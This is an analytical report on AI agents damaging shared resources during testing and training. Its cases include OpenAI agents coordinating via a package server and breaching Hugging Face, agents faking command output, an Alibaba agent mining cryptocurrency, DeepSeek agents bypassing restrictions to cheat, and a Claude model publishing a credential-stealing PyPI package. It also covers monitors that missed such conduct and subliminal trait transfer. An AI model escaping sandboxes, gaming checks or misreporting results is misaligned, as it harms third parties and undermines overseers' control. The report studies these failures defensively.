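Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from June 26 to July 13, and almost all their material dates from July 7 or later. They did not investigate the training runs in which the first board appeared, the later break-in to the company's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

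Within that period they had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main board and about 1,300 complete records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that these records covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

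The main weakness is that people could read only a small part of the material. Many records ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of the two used in the attack, though it ran only about 5 per cent of the agents. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

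The records were not fully reliable either, because some agents had learned to fake the results of their commands. The investigators found faked results in about 7 per cent of the records, always as small, obvious tests. These problems make the exact percentages for motive uncertain. They cast less doubt on the board's existence and the number of messages on it, which the investigators could establish from the server's contents.

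### Why nobody stopped it sooner

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the company therefore knew more than a month before the attack that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop.

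When the server failed a week later, the people leading the response did not know what the earlier teams had seen. They found that somebody had gained administrator access to a server and treated this as a familiar security problem, closing the flaw and rebuilding the machine. OpenAI now writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety and security incidents. The test may also have made the signs look less alarming, since an agent taking ExploitGym is supposed to attack software.

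OpenAI already used monitors that read models' reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. These could have recognised the behaviour, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after improving the monitors with knowledge of what had happened, so the estimate probably overstates what they would have caught in July.

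OpenAI took almost eight days to notice anything after its agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On July 19, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems triggered an alert. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because the attacker had used them. According to Willison, this is how OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own system. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21.

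This time OpenAI removed the shared resource. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created. It then cut the research sandboxes off from the package server and later removed the server from that environment. By July 25, it had stopped all use and training of the model that led the attack. OpenAI also announced longer-term changes to its research security and how it trains models.

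### Whether it was an outlier

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It also argues the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour. In later experiments, models given the instructions and software setup of those products were less than a hundredth as likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. In the records OpenAI tested, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

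The security engineer Marius Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a classic failure to separate systems, because every agent could reach a shared component that had network access. He writes that engineers have had trouble with sandboxes for more than 30 years, and that modern designs assume someone will eventually break out. In his view, OpenAI did not make that assumption. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and notes that the company has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

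Horatau is right about the design, but he gives too little weight to the agents' abilities. They found several flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Less capable agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face, though they might still have left notes on the server or overloaded it.

OpenAI's chronology is also evidence against calling the incident an "outlier". Agents with impossible tasks started leaving notes in May, and they rebuilt the board in July almost as soon as the tests resumed. The three causes that OpenAI names also tend to occur together. A model that rarely gives up will spend longest on a task it cannot do, and OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent, and it admits that it cannot easily ensure that every task in a large training run is solvable. The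 problem also extends beyond OpenAI, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

The argument about production safeguards is stronger for customers' use of the models than for OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work because they would have prevented it from measuring everything the models could do. It could have monitored the agents' reasoning without affecting the measurement. But such a monitor is designed to detect misconduct, and enough agents can overload a server even if they make only permitted requests.

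## Training agents on shared machines: Alibaba's ROME and DeepSeek's sandboxes

OpenAI's sandboxes affected one another through a server they reached over a network. Sandboxes also share the machines they run on, and during training one machine may run thousands of them. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that train agents this way, have reported problems. An Alibaba agent mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training, and DeepSeek's agents crashed shared systems, usually by accident.

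### Why one machine holds thousands of sandboxes

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt needs its own sandbox with the right files and software. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the system DeepSeek built to supply these sandboxes. One job can request 32,000 sandboxes at once. A cluster of about 160 machines has held about 380,000 at the same time, more than twelve for every processor core.

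The machines can handle the load because most sandboxes are idle most of the time. After an agent runs a command, its sandbox waits while the model, which runs on other machines, generates the next step. About 90 per cent of DeepSeek's sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5 per cent of the processor capacity requested for them, and Amazon's are similar. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that sandboxes in two sets of training runs spent 74 to 91 per cent of their time waiting for the model.

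DeepSeek therefore overcommits its machines, allocating more capacity to the sandboxes on each machine than it has. Suppose 1,000 sandboxes each request two cores on a machine with 192. The requests add up to 2,000 cores, but at 5 per cent use the sandboxes need only 100 on average. If 100 of them start compiling software at once and use everything they requested, however, they need 200 cores, and work on the machine slows down.

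Most of DeepSeek's sandboxes are containers or microVMs. A container has its own files and processes but shares a kernel with the other containers on the same machine. DeepSeek runs its containers inside a larger virtual machine, so the kernel they share is not the one that controls the hardware. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It needs more memory than a container and starts more slowly. DeepSeek has run about 800 microVMs on one machine, compared with 3,200 containers.

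Both kinds of sandbox share processor cores, memory and a local disk with others on the same machine, and they load their software from a storage system shared by the whole cluster. DeepSeek also lets microVMs on the same machine share one in-memory copy of recently read files, which cut peak memory use by 40 per cent in a test. This sharing may make the microVMs less private, since memory of this kind leaked timing information in the experiments in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*.

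### ROME and the diverted processors

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an agent model from a team affiliated with Alibaba. The team's sandbox system can run tens of thousands of environments at once. According to the paper, if an agent crashes or damages its files, the failure stays inside its sandbox and does not interfere with other tasks on the machine.

The same paper reports behaviour that got past the sandbox. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several runs.

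The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the commands that led to it. The agent had diverted graphics processors (GPUs) from training to mining, though mining was neither part of any task nor needed for one. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud.

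The matching is good evidence that the agent's own commands produced the traffic, because an outside attacker working independently would have had no reason to be active only during those episodes. The logs are also evidence against the suggestion that an employee was mining on the side. They are weaker evidence about why the agent issued those commands, because an attacker could have prompted them by hiding instructions in material that the agent read.

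The paper does not give the number of GPUs involved, how long the mining lasted or how many episodes included it, so the loss to training could have been trivial or serious. It also does not describe the tasks or quote the agent's reasoning. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to a request for comment.

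The paper calls the events "instrumental side effects" of training and does not explain the phrase. Others have attributed motives to the agent that the paper does not support. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the agent concluded that money would help it complete its task. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a way to achieve a high score, though it also says that the trigger is unclear.

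The agent may not have been ROME. A commenter on the LessWrong post noticed that the paper describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, although the paper also says the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning. Stronger models, including Claude and a larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family, produced some of the training data, so one of them may have been responsible.

Another commenter quotes a later statement on X and attributes it to Alibaba. According to the statement, a model was asked to investigate abnormal processor use on a server, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The statement also says that monitoring caught this immediately and that nothing outside an isolated sandbox was affected. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports that the violations recurred, that the team at first misread them, and that the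 behaviour went "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox". The paper deserves more weight because it explains how the team investigated, whereas the statement is a few sentences on social media.

Blocking all outgoing traffic would have stopped the agent from making money by mining, but it would not have stopped the mining from taking GPUs away from training. Even a simulated miner uses processor time if it performs real calculations. The known loss fell on Alibaba's own training, and the paper reports no harm to other customers of its cloud.

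### Ordinary commands that broke shared systems

DeepSeek reports that one of its agents searched for some text in every file it could see, starting from the top of the file system. On Linux, some of those files are not stored on a disk, and the kernel runs code to produce their contents when a program reads them. Reading one such file triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. When containers share a kernel, a crash like this stops all of them, including those whose agents did nothing unusual.

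Another agent ran a standard command called "yes", which prints the same line repeatedly until somebody stops it. DeepSeek's software saves commands' output so that researchers can collect it later, and the saved output grew to tens of gigabytes. A third agent was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine, but it ran the attack commands in its own container by mistake and crashed the kernel it was using.

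In a fourth case, DeepSeek's agents had been cheating by searching log files and internal communication channels for leftover answers, so the company restricted access to both. One agent tried to get around the restriction by swapping the stored contents of a protected file with those of a file it could open. The attempt corrupted the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down.

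None of the four agents is known to have intended to harm another task. The text search and the endless printing were normal uses of ordinary commands, and the third agent ran something in the wrong place by mistake. The fourth agent tried to cheat, but it was looking for an answer and had nothing to gain from a broken file system. A safeguard designed to detect bad intentions would have had little to detect in the first three cases.

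Huang and colleagues show that ordinary work can damage the resources sandboxes share, but they do not report how often such failures happen or how many other tasks each one stopped. The damage matters for training, they explain, because agents fail tasks they might have solved when a service they depend on goes down, and the model then learns from wrong scores.

DeepSeek now controls which files and communication channels an agent's processes can use, even when the agent has full administrator rights inside its sandbox. It also limits which network services each sandbox can reach. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering kernel bugs. Running each task in a microVM with its own kernel would contain most crashes of this kind, but the highest density DeepSeek reports for microVMs is a quarter of that for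 containers.

### A chess program with busy neighbours

Sandboxes can also slow one another down, even when nothing breaks. Some of DeepSeek's tasks, such as games with timed moves, have strict time limits. The company calls these tasks latency-sensitive. It calls most of the others best-effort, meaning they can wait.

To measure the slowdown, Huang and colleagues ran a latency-sensitive chess application on a test cluster alongside best-effort work that used between 10 and 50 per cent of the machine's capacity. They compared the time the application took for each step with the time it took without that work. They did this first without protection, then with a scheduling priority, and finally with both the priority and a second measure called core scheduling.

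Without protection, each step took 45.2 per cent longer at 50 per cent background load. The scheduling priority lets best-effort work run on a processor only when no latency-sensitive task needs it, but this improved the step time by at most 3.4 per cent.

This is because each core in these processors can run two programs at once. The operating system treats the core as two processors, but both use the same calculating circuits. The priority keeps best-effort work off the chess application's half of the core but lets that work run on the other half. Half of the machine's capacity was free, so the application probably seldom had to wait for a turn anyway.

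Core scheduling stops unrelated best-effort work from using the other half of the core. With both the priority and core scheduling in place, the step time stayed close to normal at low background load and rose by 17.3 per cent at 50 per cent load. At 50 per cent load, a step that takes one second without neighbours would take about 1.45 seconds with no protection, at least 1.40 with the priority alone and 1.17 with both. However, half a core may sit idle while best-effort work waits, much as reserved time slots waste capacity when used to close Lampson's load channel.

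More than a third of the original slowdown therefore remained. Huang and colleagues attribute it mainly to three things that core scheduling does not divide: the processor's top speed, which falls when many cores are busy, and the memory connection and large cache that all the cores share. DeepSeek could have limited each task's use of the memory connection but judged the remaining slowdown tolerable. That is reasonable for chess, but it falls short of noninterference because the application's speed still depends on what its neighbours do.

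The experiment covers one application, with a background load of at most 50 per cent. DeepSeek's production cluster runs close to full. The priority would probably help more there, because tasks would have to queue, but competition for the cache and the memory connection would probably be worse.

### When quotas protect the neighbours

A priority decides who goes first, while a quota limits how much one sandbox can take. Whether quotas protect the other sandboxes depends on their total. If a machine has capacity C and its n sandboxes have quotas q₁ to qₙ, each sandbox can count on its full quota only if

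q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ C

Overcommitting means deliberately breaking this condition. Huang and colleagues give the example of a container with a memory limit of 4 gigabytes. If all 3,200 containers on a machine had that limit, their limits would total nearly 13 terabytes, while DeepSeek's machines average about 1.6 terabytes of memory each. The machine could run out of memory even if every container stayed within its quota.

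DeepSeek reduces this risk by reclaiming unused memory from idle sandboxes. Each machine also rejects new sandboxes when it is short of capacity, but this does not help if the sandboxes already on it all grow at once.

Amazon satisfies the condition by reserving each sandbox's full processor and memory allowance. One of its common machine types has enough processor capacity for 46 standard sandboxes but holds only 21 because of its memory limit. In a sample of 198 sandboxes, average use was 10.5 per cent of the requested processor capacity and 1.9 per cent of the requested memory. But Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost only 1.7 to 4.0 per cent as much as the GPUs in the same training runs, so a developer can afford to leave memory idle to prevent sandboxes from depriving one another of resources.

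A quota also has to count the right thing. A limit on the files an agent writes might have missed the endless printing at DeepSeek, because the platform's own software recorded the output. Amazon's system addresses this by limiting how much output it keeps from each command. No quota on memory or processor time would have prevented the kernel crash, since the agent only had to read one file to cause it. Amazon's sandboxes also share a kernel, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that they are safe from a malicious neighbour.

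Reserving memory and processors in full did not protect Amazon's jobs from one another either, because every new sandbox has to pass through shared services that approve the request and assign a network address. One evaluation requested sandboxes without spacing out its requests, which disrupted approvals for the team's own work and for other jobs on the cluster, regardless of what the agents did inside the sandboxes.

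Amazon's team responded by spacing out requests and running three copies of the approval service instead of one. Spreading new sandboxes over more machines also helped them get addresses. In one test of 1,000 sandboxes, the default scheduler put up to 65 on a single machine, and 254 sandboxes failed to get an address at the first attempt. When the team had the scheduler spread them evenly, no machine received more than three, and no sandbox failed to get an address. Request rate limits still apply to each job separately, so several jobs can together overload the approval service even if each stays within its limit.

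## A Claude test and the public Python registry: harm through supply chains of software and data

DeepSeek and Amazon each own the clusters their sandboxes run on, so they bear most of the loss when a service breaks. A public package registry, by contrast, serves people all over the world. In July 2026, a Claude model taking a security test published a harmful package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry where most Python programmers get their software. The package ran on 15 outside machines, and the model used what it collected from them to enter the database of a security company it had not previously encountered.

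The model could publish the package only because its test was connected to the internet by mistake. Even without an internet connection, a model can do harm through packages and datasets, by recommending software that does not exist or by writing text that changes the behaviour of another model trained on it.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic, which develops Claude, began reviewing its security tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which the company's models broke into the systems of three organisations.

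All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open without either company knowing. The instructions did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

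In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, an unreleased research model lost its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after recognising that the company was real. In the sixth run, Claude Mythos 5 published the package.

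Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of what a model does once a test has gone wrong in this way. Anthropic later simulated a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

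### One package, fifteen machines

Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. It found a document with instructions for one of the company's users to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public Python registry. The model reasoned that if it published a package with that name, the company's machines would install it. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to buy a phone number. It eventually uploaded a package that collected credentials from machines that installed it.

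Anthropic first reported that the package was available for about an hour. In *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, Hakan (2026) checked this against public records, which show that PyPI blocked the package within 18 minutes of its publication on July 18 and that the standard Python installer downloaded it 19 times that day. Anthropic's count of 15 is compatible with the 19 downloads, because a machine can download a package twice or download it without running it.

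Anthropic now believes that all 15 machines belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check whether they are harmful. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials while installing the package, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. The model assumed the scanners were scripted actors in the exercise.

The vendor's software fetched the package because it routinely fetches new packages from PyPI, and it would have fetched the same file from any other publisher. The model changed the contents of a shared resource without selecting this vendor, and the harm fell on whoever used those contents first.

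According to Anthropic's July account, the scanner had treated packages from PyPI as safe. If the vendors were deliberately looking for malware, they trusted their own sandboxes, not the packages, and depended on the registry without believing that everything on it was safe. In at least one of these sandboxes, a package could reach credentials that worked outside it.

### What the open connection explains

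The model had working internet access, so this case alone does not refute the argument from isolation. OpenAI's agents needed an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, but this model did not. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out", but Axios corrected its own story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to clarify that by Anthropic's account they had not escaped. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

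The open connection explains how the model reached PyPI, but not why this vendor was harmed. If someone had noticed the connection beforehand and listed every system the model was likely to contact, the list might have included PyPI, but nobody would have thought to add a security company that happened to scan new uploads. To find the people at risk, the developer would have had to ask who installs software from the registry.

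The model did need its own connection to enter the vendor's database. If Anthropic had cut the model off just after the upload, it could not have used the stolen credentials, but the package would still have run on the same machines. A sandbox that can download from a registry but cannot publish to it prevents this particular harm.

The number of victims also depends on who uses the resource. In March 2026, human attackers put malware into new releases of LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting programs to AI models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), these releases were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and removal. That is about 780 downloads a minute, nearly half of LiteLLM's usual 1,700. The rate was this high because many systems automatically install the newest version. Mythos 5 published its package under a name that almost nobody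 had a reason to install, which probably limited the damage more than the speed of the removal did.

### A harmful act without a target

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic thought it had inferred too much from what the models had written about their own beliefs.

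Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one item at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the items probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only about 1 per cent of its steps. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention the possibility, but its actions did not change significantly. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when it read an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

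Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no goal beyond the exercise. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido told Nolan that the apparent lack of real-time monitoring during the tests was concerning.

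### What checks at the registry can catch

Anyone can publish on PyPI, which receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. PyPI relies heavily on outside researchers who scan packages and report malware. Reports from people with a good record can trigger an automatic quarantine, which prevents easy installation. This may reconcile two accounts of how the Mythos 5 package was taken down. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic systems, while Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an Austrian newspaper story, credits a security expert in Vienna who spotted the package and warned about it.

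PyPI often removes malicious packages quickly. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) counted more than 2,000 malware reports and said it handled 66 per cent of them within four hours and 92 per cent within a day. On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two tampered versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. PyPI blocked the first after about 31 minutes and the second after about 8, according to *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026).

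PyPI recommends that users protect themselves by setting installers to ignore anything published recently, for example in the last three days. A three-day wait would have kept out the Mythos 5 package and both tampered versions of Agent Framework, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them. Waiting also works only if somebody else examines the package in the meantime, and in the Mythos 5 case the harmful code ran on the machines that were examining the package.

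PyPI also recommends lock files, which record the exact version of each package and a checksum of its contents, so that a later installation cannot silently bring in new code. They do not help someone who chooses a bad version to begin with. Digital signatures are limited in a similar way, because a valid signature establishes where a package came from but not whether an attacker has compromised that source. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's official release system built and signed a version that stole credentials.

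### Packages that models invent

Mythos 5 had its opening because a document named a package that nobody had published. Language models also create such openings when they write code for programmers, by recommending nonexistent packages with plausible names. Usually the installation fails. But if someone has noticed that models recommend a name and has registered it, the programmer installs whatever that person uploaded.

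The model needs no network connection for this and no information about the stranger. But someone must follow its advice, so its text output is an interface with the programmer. Software that contains the bad package can then harm the programmer's customers, who may never use an AI model.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often this happens in *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security, 2025). They gave 16 models programming questions from a set of about 40,000, some from the website Stack Overflow and some written by a language model. According to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7 per cent of the packages the models recommended did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names.

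Newer figures vary widely with the model and the method. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, several of them very small. One of the smallest invented 63.1 per cent of the packages it recommended for the programming language Rust. In one comparison, the average over all models was 24.7 per cent. It would have been 32.3 per cent if the researchers had counted as invented the modules that come with the language, which are real but do not appear in a simple search of the registry.

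In April 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* made the same kind of measurement as Spracklen on five larger commercial and open models, and found a narrower range of rates and a continuing danger. Refusals complicate such comparisons, because a model that declines to answer cannot invent a package. Refusal rates ranged from 1.27 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini.

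Models do much worse when the user supplies the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a request for help with a nonexistent package fooled 16 of 17 models. One replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. The model that made things up least often overall in the study accepted another false name and added that the package came from Microsoft, which gives the programmer a reason not to check whether it exists.

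Looking a name up in the registry before installing catches an invented name only until somebody registers it, because the lookup shows only whether the package exists. A list of packages saved before the registration is safer, although it goes out of date. Registries could also reserve the names that models invent most often, since researchers can collect them as easily as attackers can. A three-day wait offers less protection here than against a tampered release, because the attacker can register a name and leave the package harmless until people start to install it.

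### Traits that pass through training data

Model output can also reach other people as training data. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The text is then a shared resource for everyone who trains on it and everyone who later uses the resulting models.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on a trait it has no apparent connection to. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They train a student model on the results, which never mention cats. The student sometimes picks up the obsession anyway, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and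 the GPT-4.1 models, and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

Researchers have also used teachers with a more serious trait than a favourite animal, such as a tendency towards misaligned behaviour, and data made up of computer code or written reasoning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that researchers filter out references to the trait and train a second student on output from a model without the trait. If only the student trained on the teacher's output acquires the trait, that output must have carried it.

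Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between models with different origins, and their theory offers a reason. Let w be the starting weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and suppose that teacher and student share them. The teacher's weights are w + t, where t is a small change that produces the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about Jt, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student starts at w and takes one training step towards the teacher's output. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's weights change by

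s = ηJᵀJt

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

t · s = η|Jt|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so in this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever their outputs on the training data differ, even if the data contain only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap is not guaranteed to be positive. The argument covers only one small step and does not establish how much of the trait the student acquires.

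Later experiments indicate that a shared origin helps transfer but is not necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent between models with the same origin, but can occur between others if the training questions cover many subjects. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the conditions one at a time and found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. It also found transfer without LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. This is evidence against the earlier paper that attributed the effect to LoRA.

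*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that when each student taught the next, a trait faded only slowly after the first student acquired it. Outsiders can no longer repeat the original GPT experiments, because the training service that Cloud and colleagues used has closed. Many of the experiments also involve harmless preferences and train the student on the output of a single teacher chosen for its trait. They are good evidence that data can carry a trait past a filter, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens when developers mix data from many sources.

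A teacher model can pass on a trait just by continuing lists of numbers in its usual way, without deliberately encoding it. A program that leaked data through Lampson's billing channel, by contrast, had to encode the data in the amount of the bill. A developer could keep the teacher permanently offline and still release the trait by copying the teacher's output into a training set.

Filtering catches text that mentions the trait, but in these experiments the trait still got through. Statistical checks may catch some of what filtering misses. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that in some models the frequency of each number carried much of the signal, so comparing those frequencies with the output of a model without the trait might reveal it.

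Developers can also test the student after training, but they need to test broadly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students may pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own, so a teacher that prefers emerald might produce a student that prefers some other colour. Developers who have both the teacher and the original model can also measure whether training has moved the student's internal activity in the teacher's direction, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* does. Someone who downloads a public dataset often has neither model, and may not know that a model wrote the data.

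## Claude Mythos Preview and the people who fix software: harm through human attention

A faulty package or dataset does damage through its contents, but even a correct bug report can take up a day of somebody's work. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It gave selected partners access and also used the model to search other people's software. Programmers who had never used the model then had to deal with what it found.

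A restricted release like this limits who can give the model instructions, but not the work its findings create. Somebody has to check each finding, write a patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw) and publish a new version. The time of the people who do this is a shared resource, because everyone who uses the software depends on it.

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, fix open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, said in a talk that the typical project has just one maintainer (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

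### What Anthropic found and what maintainers fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model defensively, on April 7. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Anthropic said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like this.

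Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious (high or critical severity). Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. Of these, they judged 90.6 per cent to be real but only 62.4 per cent to be serious.

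By then Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws still to report. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the finder of a flaw publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the workload of already overloaded maintainers.

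Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives the counts for November 2. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the number of reports and patches the dashboard showed in May. These figures cover flaws of every severity.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
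| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent. But the number still unpatched almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic reported flaws much faster than maintainers released patches.

The 90-day period explains less of the gap now than it did in May, because it ended in August for everything Anthropic had reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, 967 would still have no patch. Not all of the 967 need one. Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports by May without checking them first, so some were probably mistaken, and *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic has since removed many duplicates from its totals.

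VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the figures differ because VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger figure is the better measure of how much maintainers have repaired. VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, which may help explain its harsh tone.

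### curl: better reports and more work

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over networks. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and online services. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws between $500 and $10,000, depending on severity. It ended this bounty early in 2026 because people were sending in too many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. One named a function that curl does not have and came with faked output from a debugging tool. Stenberg estimated that one report in six had once described a real security flaw, and that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30.

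Stenberg had already tried making reporters declare their use of AI, banning them and shaming them in public, but none of it worked for long. In March, the reports improved. When someone on social media asked what the project had done, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

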